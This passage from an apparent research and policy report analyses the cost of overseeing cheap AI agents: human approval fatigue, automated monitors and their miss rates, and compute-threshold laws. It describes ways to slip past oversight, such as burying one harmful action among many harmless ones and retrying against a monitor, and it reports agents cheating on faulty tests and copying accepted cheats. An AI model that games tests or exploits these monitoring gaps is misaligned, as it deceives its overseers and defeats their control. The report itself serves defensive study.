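Curl's experience suggests that many people are now searching for flaws independently. All of the hundreds of reports the project received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and whenever it publishes a fix, many researchers use their own models to look for similar mistakes. Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have found the 45 flaws if Anthropic had not. This is some of the better evidence that more people are running capable agents, though it doesn't show which models they use or what they pay.

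One of the few published costs for agent work related to curl is for a harmless project. In November, someone released a version of curl that agents had rewritten in the programming language Rust, and put the cost at $8,600. The agents produced 340,000 lines of code in a little over three weeks. In the same period, curl's maintainers and contributors fixed more than 200 bugs in the original, and the Rust version included none of those fixes.

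## Measurements of oversight: the cost and time of checking an agent

Having a person check an AI agent's decision can cost over a thousand times as much as the decision itself, and people who check many decisions miss many problems. In the largest test so far, paid testers stopped 14% of dangerous commands, while an automated monitor stopped 89%. Automated monitoring is also cheap enough to keep up with agents, as long as it rarely has to refer a decision to a person.

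These measurements are the most direct test of the claim that oversight becomes harder as agents get cheaper and faster. Most come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which studied their own programming agents. They provide much less evidence about other kinds of work, and none about agents that people run on private machines.

### What a minute of attention costs

If a reviewer earns $40 an hour and spends one minute on each decision, each review costs $0.67. That is over 1,200 times the cost of an agent step with GPT-6 Luna ($0.00054) and about 20 times the cost of the same step with Claude Fable 5.2.

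An agent that acts every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day. Reviewing them all would take 144 hours and cost $5,760, compared with $4.70 to run the agent.

People can work faster than that. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant, and those who had to approve every action spent about 8 seconds on each. At that pace, approving everything one agent does in a day would still take 19 hours, and each approval would cost 160 times as much as the Luna step.

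Cheaper inference lets a deployer create more work for reviewers, though it doesn't raise the cost of each review. If prices fell tenfold, the same $4.70 a day would pay for ten agents, which together would make 86,400 decisions a day.

### The intervention window

To stop an agent in time, an overseer has to get through three steps before the intervention window closes:

Time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the agent < intervention window

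If a person needs five minutes to check an agent that acts every two seconds, the agent will take 150 actions in that time, and a thousand such agents will take 150,000.

Most of those actions can be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about 1 of the 150 actions and 1,200 of the 150,000 would be irreversible. The share is approximate because Claude judged each call without seeing the rest of the job.

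Slowing all the agents down tenfold would reduce the 1,200 irreversible actions to 120, but the work would take ten times as long. Holding back only the irreversible actions would reduce that number to zero if the software could recognise them all, and the other 99.2% of actions could go ahead at full speed. Reversibility therefore matters more than speed alone. Even a slow agent can do permanent damage with one command, and speed adds little lasting harm when someone can restore what the agent changed.

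Even so, asking a person to approve every irreversible action is expensive. An agent that acts every ten seconds would ask 69 times a day. At a minute each, those approvals would cost $46 a day, about ten times as much as running the agent with Luna. Making the actions reversible is cheaper. If a deletion only hides the data for a week, or an email waits an hour before it goes out, the overseer has time to step in without approving each one.

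Approval requests often don't make clear what is at stake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, recommends that requests show whether the user could recover from the action.

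### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans come up less often and describe the whole job, which probably makes them easier to judge.

Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. 62% of users have at some point either done this or told the agent to stop asking for permission to run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

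People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks this means experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving each action.

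Anthropic also had Claude infer why users had stepped in from a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the results only partly support that view. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most of this is ordinary management of the work, and it doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous action in time.

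The median agent turn lasts 45 seconds, so a person who takes five minutes to respond will usually find that the agent has already stopped. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 270 actions in 45 minutes.

People are also less involved in harder work. When customers used Claude through their own software, Anthropic could see some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. It couldn't see checks that customers made later in their own systems, so the true figures may be higher.

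### What people catch

Most requests are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To measure what people miss, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who used a programming agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

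The testers caught only six commands that the monitor missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to review every request.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so 14% is probably too low for someone guarding a live database. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing approval requests with its monitor. Anthropic reports a smaller advantage for the monitor in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. Users chose which mode to use, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

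Testers paid less attention as requests accumulated, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An agent that asks for approval of every action, takes ten seconds to prepare each one and waits eight seconds for an answer would reach its fiftieth request in 15 minutes.

Asking people to approve fewer actions may not be enough to make them catch the ones they should block. The assistant in Yan's experiment took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight of the necessary actions and left the other ten for them to review, including all seven that went too far. This group let through 46% of the seven.

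A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions that went too far, the group approved 67% of them. It blocked the fewest of these actions overall, yet all three groups reported feeling in control.

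Yan's sessions involved only about two minutes of supervision, so they provide little evidence about fatigue. Approving an extra action wasn't always a mistake. Among people who were asked about every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue could make additional checks harmful. In one version, a reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 actions by a programming agent, most chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action, because checking the less risky actions made the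 reviewer less reliable on the dangerous ones.

The pattern follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, so it shows what could happen but isn't evidence of how people behave. Anthropic's testers also got worse as they went on, but they were far from perfect at the start.

An attacker could exploit this by burying one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the software asked about nearly every action, an attacker who added 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of getting the harmful one approved. With Luna, 50 agent steps cost 2.7 cents. When the software asked about only a quarter of routine actions, the reviewer stayed alert until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that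 Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause it.

The effects of overseeing agents may outlast a single session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on automation lose practice in the skills they need to judge it. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so it is still uncertain how quickly people who oversee agents lose these skills. They recommend training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating them between jobs and designing software that makes them stop and think. All of these measures would make human review more expensive.

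Even an alert reviewer can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. An agent may have good reasons to read a customer list and, separately, to email a supplier, but doing one after the other could leak the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

### How well automated monitors work

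OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits the files it can change and blocks network access. It needs approval to do anything beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes handing these approvals to a separate AI agent.

In an illustration from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If a person took a minute to review each action, reviewing all 720 would cost $480, while reviewing only the three that reached the user would cost $2. The 10,000 decisions would cost $5.40 with Luna.

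On artificial test cases, the reviewing agent refused 90% of actions that exceeded the user's instructions and 99% of those caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. But it never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions.

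Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code works in two stages. A fast filter first answers yes or no to whether an action should be blocked, and is told to block if in doubt. If it answers yes, the model looks at the action again and reasons about it before deciding. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates:

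| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is based on only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

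When the monitor blocks an action, the agent is instructed to look for a safer way. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a retry and doesn't take up a person's time. But an agent may also get several chances to do something dangerous. If it made three attempts and the monitor had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Anthropic limits these attempts by calling in a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

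A cheap model can be a poor monitor. In the office trials, simple programmed rules caught the violations that Gemini 3 Flash missed. Rules work well when a deployer can list the forbidden actions in advance. Judging whether a user meant to allow something is harder, and Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models did it better.

Simple checks add very little delay. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a small model could judge whether a text is safe in a millisecond or less on a chip that they have designed but their company has not yet built. That would be 38 to 39 times faster than on Nvidia's B300, which implies that the B300 needs at most about 40 milliseconds, or 2% of a two-second agent step. A monitor that has to reason takes longer. If the new chip works as designed, it would also cut an agent's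 average reasoning turn from 2.46 seconds to 0.057 seconds, leaving people even less time to step in.

Checking a run after it ends allows a more thorough review. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs by its own programming agents and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, at most one for every 10,000 runs. The monitor reviewed each run within 30 minutes of its end, which may be soon enough to cancel a stolen password or restore a file but is too late to stop a deletion.

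OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the several layers of monitoring the company was using by October. Probes first look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, and then a reviewing model, investigating agents and finally people provide further checks. These probes require access to the model's internals, so a deployer who rents a closed model has to rely on its provider for them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in place in July.

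### A million actions a day

At scale, even a small error rate creates a lot of work for human reviewers. If a company runs 116 agents and each takes one action every ten seconds, together they take about a million actions a day. With Luna, this costs $540. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of those actions for human review, people have to check 10,000 cases a day.

At one minute per case, the daily cost for different rates is:

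| Share of actions sent to people | Cases | Hours of review | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (Anthropic's fast filter) | 85,000 | 1,417 | $56,667 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 167 | $6,667 |
| 0.4% (Anthropic's two stages) | 4,000 | 67 | $2,667 |
| 0.03% (requests to users in OpenAI's illustration) | 300 | 5 | $200 |

Anthropic returns most blocked actions to the agent, so its own review bill would be much lower than these figures.

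Suppose that ten of the million actions are dangerous, and the monitor with the 1% false-alarm rate catches nine. Fewer than one in every thousand actions it flags would be dangerous. If reviewers were no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, they would stop about one of the nine.

A deployer can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. At the error rates in Anthropic's tests, using both stages instead of the fast filter alone would save $54,000 in reviews each day and let through about one more dangerous action a day. Assuming reviewers never made a mistake, the extra reviews from using the fast filter alone would be worth paying for only if a dangerous action did more than about $52,000 of damage on average. False alarms can also discourage people from using a defence. OpenAI concluded from its work on automated code review that accurate alerts matter more for usability than catching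 every problem, because people won't use a defence that gets in their way.

### When cheap inference makes monitoring cheaper

Monitors run on the same kinds of models as agents, so price cuts reduce their cost too. Whether monitoring becomes cheaper relative to the agent depends on how much of it people do:

Relative cost of monitoring = (cost of automated check + share sent to people × cost of human review) ÷ cost of agent's decision

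If all inference prices fall tenfold, the automated check and the agent's decision both cost a tenth as much, so the ratio between them stays the same. The cost of human review becomes ten times as large relative to the agent's. At Luna's current price, human review costs more than the agent if people review more than about one action in 1,200. After a tenfold price cut, the limit would be one in 12,000. To keep the relative cost of monitoring constant, a deployer would have to send people a smaller share of actions as inference gets cheaper.

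The automated part depends on which model watches which. Suppose a two-stage monitor reads the same 20,000 tokens as the agent in the worked example, 95% of them cached. Its first stage writes one token, and it flags 8.5% of actions for a second stage that writes 500. The cost of checking one action is then:

| Agent | Monitor | Cost of the check | Relative to the agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
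| Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.00033 | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.014 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | $0.00033 | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.014 | 26 times |

Real monitors can cost less than this. Anthropic's skips routine actions such as reading files, and it ignores much of the agent's record.

The ratio of monitoring cost to agent cost falls when a cheap model is good enough to monitor an expensive agent, and rises sharply when a cheap agent needs an expensive monitor. As very cheap agents spread, it therefore becomes more important to know whether small models can check one another's work.

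One experiment suggests that a model can catch simple cheating by agents that run on the same model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna review code written by agents that also ran on Luna. It approved only 1 of 172 attempts to cheat on a test. A real monitor would also have to avoid rejecting honest work, and it would face dangers that are harder to recognise.

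### Who pays for the monitor

Providers can cover the cost of monitoring. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its individual and team plans for the tokens its monitor uses, and announced that new sessions would use the monitor by default.

Deployers who pay for monitoring can save money by switching it off. In an OpenAI forum thread, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user asked whether the reviewing agent's work counted towards their paid usage. Someone replied that the user could disable the agent and go back to approving actions themselves if it used too many tokens. The thread doesn't show how many people do this.

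An individual who runs a Luna agent all day would pay $4.70 for the agent and about $2.80 for the Luna monitor costed above. The monitor is affordable, but it adds 60% to the bill. Approving every action by hand would take 19 hours, and a legal duty to oversee the agent wouldn't give the person more time to do it. Many people would probably neither pay for the monitor nor approve every action themselves.

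When an agent runs on a private machine, no provider turns on a monitor by default, so the owner has to install one and give it part of the machine's computing power. The owner has little reason to do this if most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people, and no reason if they are using the agent to attack others. Cheaper monitoring therefore helps mainly where a deployer wants it or a provider requires it.

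### Why checking a few agents can mislead

Overseers could save money by checking only a sample of agents. This works well if the agents behave independently, but agents that share their work can copy bad behavior from one another.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

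When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. An overseer who tested these agents one at a time would greatly underestimate how often they cheat in a team where a cheat has been accepted.

In all 84 trials where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. The other commercial models Vaid tested (all from OpenAI) and two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

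Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Conditions that neighbours shared could explain part of that gap. The team experiments are better evidence that cheating spreads, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

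When cheating clusters like this, it matters which agents an overseer checks. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents in 50 teams of 20, and an accepted cheat has appeared in five teams. At Vaid's rates, 94% of the agents in those five teams cheat and 4% of the rest do, which is 13% overall. An overseer who checks all 20 agents in one randomly chosen team has a 90% chance of picking an unaffected team and finding about one cheating agent. Checking one agent in each of 20 randomly chosen teams costs the same and has a 93% chance of including an affected team.

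In the networks where honest agents gave no warnings, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. A check in that first round would have found only about a third as many cheating agents as a check three rounds later.

Cheats also spread after they were caught. The Luna reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it. Those agents could see code that would pass the faulty test even when the reviewer had rejected it.

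Warnings worked better, especially early on. When one cheater's work was visible but not marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Once a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The rates may be very different in other work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

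## Legal and policy analysis: which controls survive falling costs

Falling costs most weaken controls that rely on agents being expensive to build or run. Controls hold up better when they rely on someone who can refuse a request, such as the company that hosts the model or the bank whose website the agent is accessing. Most existing law on advanced AI relies on expense, because it bases duties on how much computation a developer used to train a model. That amount stays the same however many people later run the model.

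Legal analysis can help assess the claim that oversight becomes harder by showing which rules apply to an agent and who has to obey them. It can't show how often anyone enforces those rules.

### Seven points of control

The table compares what each control can do about a hosted model, an open-weight model on rented machines and an open-weight model on a home computer.

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model, rented machines | Open-weight model, home computer |
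|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Binds the developer of a very large model | Binds the developer, not the person renting | Rarely applies, because models this small fall below it |
| Release of weights | Developer keeps control | No effect after publication | No effect after publication |
| Chips | Limit how many agents a provider can serve | Limit large fleets | Almost no effect |
| Cloud provider's checks on customers | Add little, because the model's provider has account records | Can identify the renter, but not easily the agent's task | No effect |
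| Hosted provider's monitoring | Strong | No effect | No effect |
| Duties on deployers | Enforceable against known businesses | Enforceable if someone can identify the deployer | Hard to enforce, and EU duties exclude private use |
| Checks by websites and services | Work if the agent needs the service | Work if the agent needs the service | Work if the agent needs the service |

The rented-machine column covers deployers who install the model themselves. Buying tokens from a company that serves an open-weight model counts as using a hosted model.

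Once a model is public, only the checks by websites and services can do much to restrain an agent on a home computer. But low prices don't necessarily push people towards home computers. Running a model at home saves so little that people with nothing to hide may as well stay with a provider that can monitor them.

### Training thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that three American states set their thresholds ten times higher and so cover fewer models.

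| Law | Threshold | Additional test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Regulators can designate smaller models | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Starts 1 January 2027 |

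Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date for both New York and Illinois. Many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

A standard approximation shows why small models escape these laws:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 30 billion parameters would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, and about 560 trillion to reach the states' threshold. But the European Commission treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so developers of many small models still have lighter EU duties, such as giving information to companies that build on those models.

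As costs fall, more developers can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that a training run of 10^26 operations will cost $31 million by 2029, down from about $155 million in 2024. Shumaker therefore warns in *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* that the state's law may capture more companies over time. Newcomers with less than $500 million in revenue, however, would still avoid the heavier duties.

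Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. In their forecast for small developers, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assumed that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years, and a new model with that ability would fall below every threshold in the table.

Critics made a similar objection to SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. They argued that a fixed threshold could eventually cover routine development while missing smaller, more efficient models with worrying abilities, according to a July analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave DeepSeek's latest models as an example under SB 53. They fell below the threshold, although in US government tests they were far easier to hijack than comparable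 American models.

The laws leave some room to adjust. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that European regulators can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities. From 2027, California's technology department must report each year on whether the state's definitions still fit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the state count of training computation also includes later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). That stops developers from staying under the limit by splitting up their training, but it makes little difference to someone who strips the safeguards from a small model, because doing so takes hardly any computation.

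A threshold in dollars becomes outdated even faster. SB 1047 also had a cost test, and by early 2025 Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars, well below the bill's cost limit. New York's law originally had a $100 million cost floor and covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions. Removing the cost floor should help the law stay effective for longer, but the loss of coverage for distilled models weakens it for cheap agents, since distillation is a common way to make a small model capable.

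Training thresholds also don't account for the computation used when someone runs the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers directly, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or make many attempts.

Applying the same thresholds to inference would not help. An agent that runs on a 30-billion-parameter model and processes 1,500 new tokens every ten seconds performs about 8 × 10^17 operations a day, so it would take about 35,000 years to reach 10^25 operations. A limit low enough to stop such an agent would also stop ordinary businesses, as Puri's comparison of harmful and legitimate workloads suggests.

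### The release of weights

A developer can't recall a model after publishing its parameters. Anyone can copy the file, change it and build it into another product under a new name. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the computing cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars. (Zhipu also goes by Z.ai, and the model is GLM-5.3.)

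Removing a model's safeguards can cost less than $0.20. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers did this with ten training examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't remove the problem, though it does let the provider inspect the training examples or withdraw the service. In the EU, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes too little computation to qualify.

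The House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and performed well, and that much of this use was hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

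DoorDash reported 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. A spending cut-off like this becomes less useful as prices fall. At GPT-6 Luna's price of $4.70 a day, an agent could run continuously for almost three years before reaching $5,000.

The report recommends building up American open-weight models and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These measures would reduce dependence on Chinese developers but would not stop an attacker from downloading a model. A good American open-weight model would give attackers another option. The committees cite breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

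Restrictions would also cost legitimate users money. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, though it could replace most of the others more easily. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, said the inquiry was politically driven and would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

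Three proposals in Congress, none of them law, would give the federal government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act scaled duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let regulators limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or the inputs used to develop them.

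Approval before release would be the most useful of these powers for open-weight models, because a refusal works only before the weights are public. It would do nothing about models already released, and an American regulator can't stop a Chinese company from publishing in China. Basing duties on a developer's size also becomes less reliable as small developers become able to train dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, while open-weight models currently match closed ones on cybersecurity within about four to seven months.

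### Chips and rented machines

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these controls assume officials can tell where a chip ends up and who uses it, but provide no way to check. By December 2025, the Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Gomes.

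Chip controls can slow a developer down without stopping it. The US Commerce Department has put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company. Zhipu still released GLM-5.3, which NIST has identified as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities so far. Export controls make almost no difference to someone who only wants to run a small model, because an ordinary graphics card is enough.

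Companies that rent out machines have more information. Their billing records show which chips a customer used and for how long. Software has also identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Even if a company recognises that a machine is running an AI model, it can't tell from that whether the agent is answering customers or attacking them.

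Some researchers want cloud providers to verify who their customers are, as banks do. In one proposal that Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and act when the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. This protects privacy, but it suits long training runs better than agents. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas a small agent needs only part of one.

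Checking every customer would cover smaller users, but it would raise costs. If a check costs $5, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a job that needs $1,000 of inference, and 83% once inference for the same job costs $6. A large company pays once and spreads the cost over thousands of jobs, while a student or a small firm might give up. A determined attacker could still split the work among several providers or use someone else's account.

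Engineers could also build controls into the chips. One design would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, and each block would stop working when its allowance of computation ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Development would take 18 months to four years, and the chips would take another four years to become widespread, which would be between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. Older chips would still work without the controls.

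Electricity use can't reveal whether someone is running AI agents on a home computer. Training BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. The home computer whose cost we estimated earlier uses 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day, which a power company couldn't tell apart from heating or a games console.

### Monitoring by the model's provider

A hosted provider can read requests, block some of them and close accounts, as Anthropic did during the 2025 spying campaign. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examined 20 ways to control inference, 15 of which rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially.

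That figure measures whether the technology exists, not whether it would work as regulation. Ansari finds that the controls are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, and that none is adequate when a capable state runs the model itself. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person checked seven and agreed with five.

European law assigns some of this work to providers. Developers of the largest models can follow a voluntary code of practice that covers risks including cyberattacks and loss of control. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. The code lets developers choose the safeguards they consider appropriate. For example, it lists tools for identifying agents and tracking incidents but does not require them.

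The main drawback of monitoring inference is the loss of privacy. Regulators can inspect a training run without learning anything about the model's eventual users, but monitoring inference means examining what people ask. It may also expose the confidential documents or medical records that agents handle for lawyers and patients. Ansari acknowledges that the law on this kind of monitoring lags behind the technology.

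Monitoring can also obstruct research. Some of the cybersecurity questions that Anthropic diverts to less capable models come from people trying to fix software. Providers can offer verified researchers more access, but researchers without a well-known employer may find it harder to qualify.

### Duties on the people who run agents

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Programming is not one of the eight, so a specialised coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would normally fall outside this requirement.

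General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their owners can use them for almost anything. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions and contracts. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

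Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this requirement assumes a person can follow an agent in real time and that its actions are reversible. PocketOS's loss of its database is a case where a stop button would not have helped.

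Deployers have weaker duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues read this as leaving a gap, because the provider must specify oversight measures but the deployer has no clear duty to implement complex ones. Requiring a person to approve every action would be an unworkable way to close the gap for cheap agents, since the reviewer would cost over a thousand times as much as the agent. A duty to run an automated monitor and delay irreversible actions would be much more realistic.

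In June 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. If prices keep falling at recent rates, agents will be far cheaper by the time the first rules take effect.

The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs an agent at home as a hobby therefore has no oversight duties under the Act, although criminal and civil law still applies. Extending the duties to private homes would be intrusive, and inspectors would have no practical way to find the agents.

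Liability is an alternative to detailed duties. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and Gomes notes that EU product liability law can reach businesses that deploy modified models. Liability gives companies a reason to buy monitoring they would otherwise skip. It works less well for cheap agents, because a person who spends $4.70 a day on one can cause damage they could never pay for. Victims would also have to find out who ran the agent. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the losses, but the premiums would burden small firms most.

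### Checks by websites and services

An agent usually needs someone else's service to move money, buy goods or post messages. The service's provider can refuse without knowing where the model runs or what it costs, so this control applies equally to hosted agents and agents run at home.

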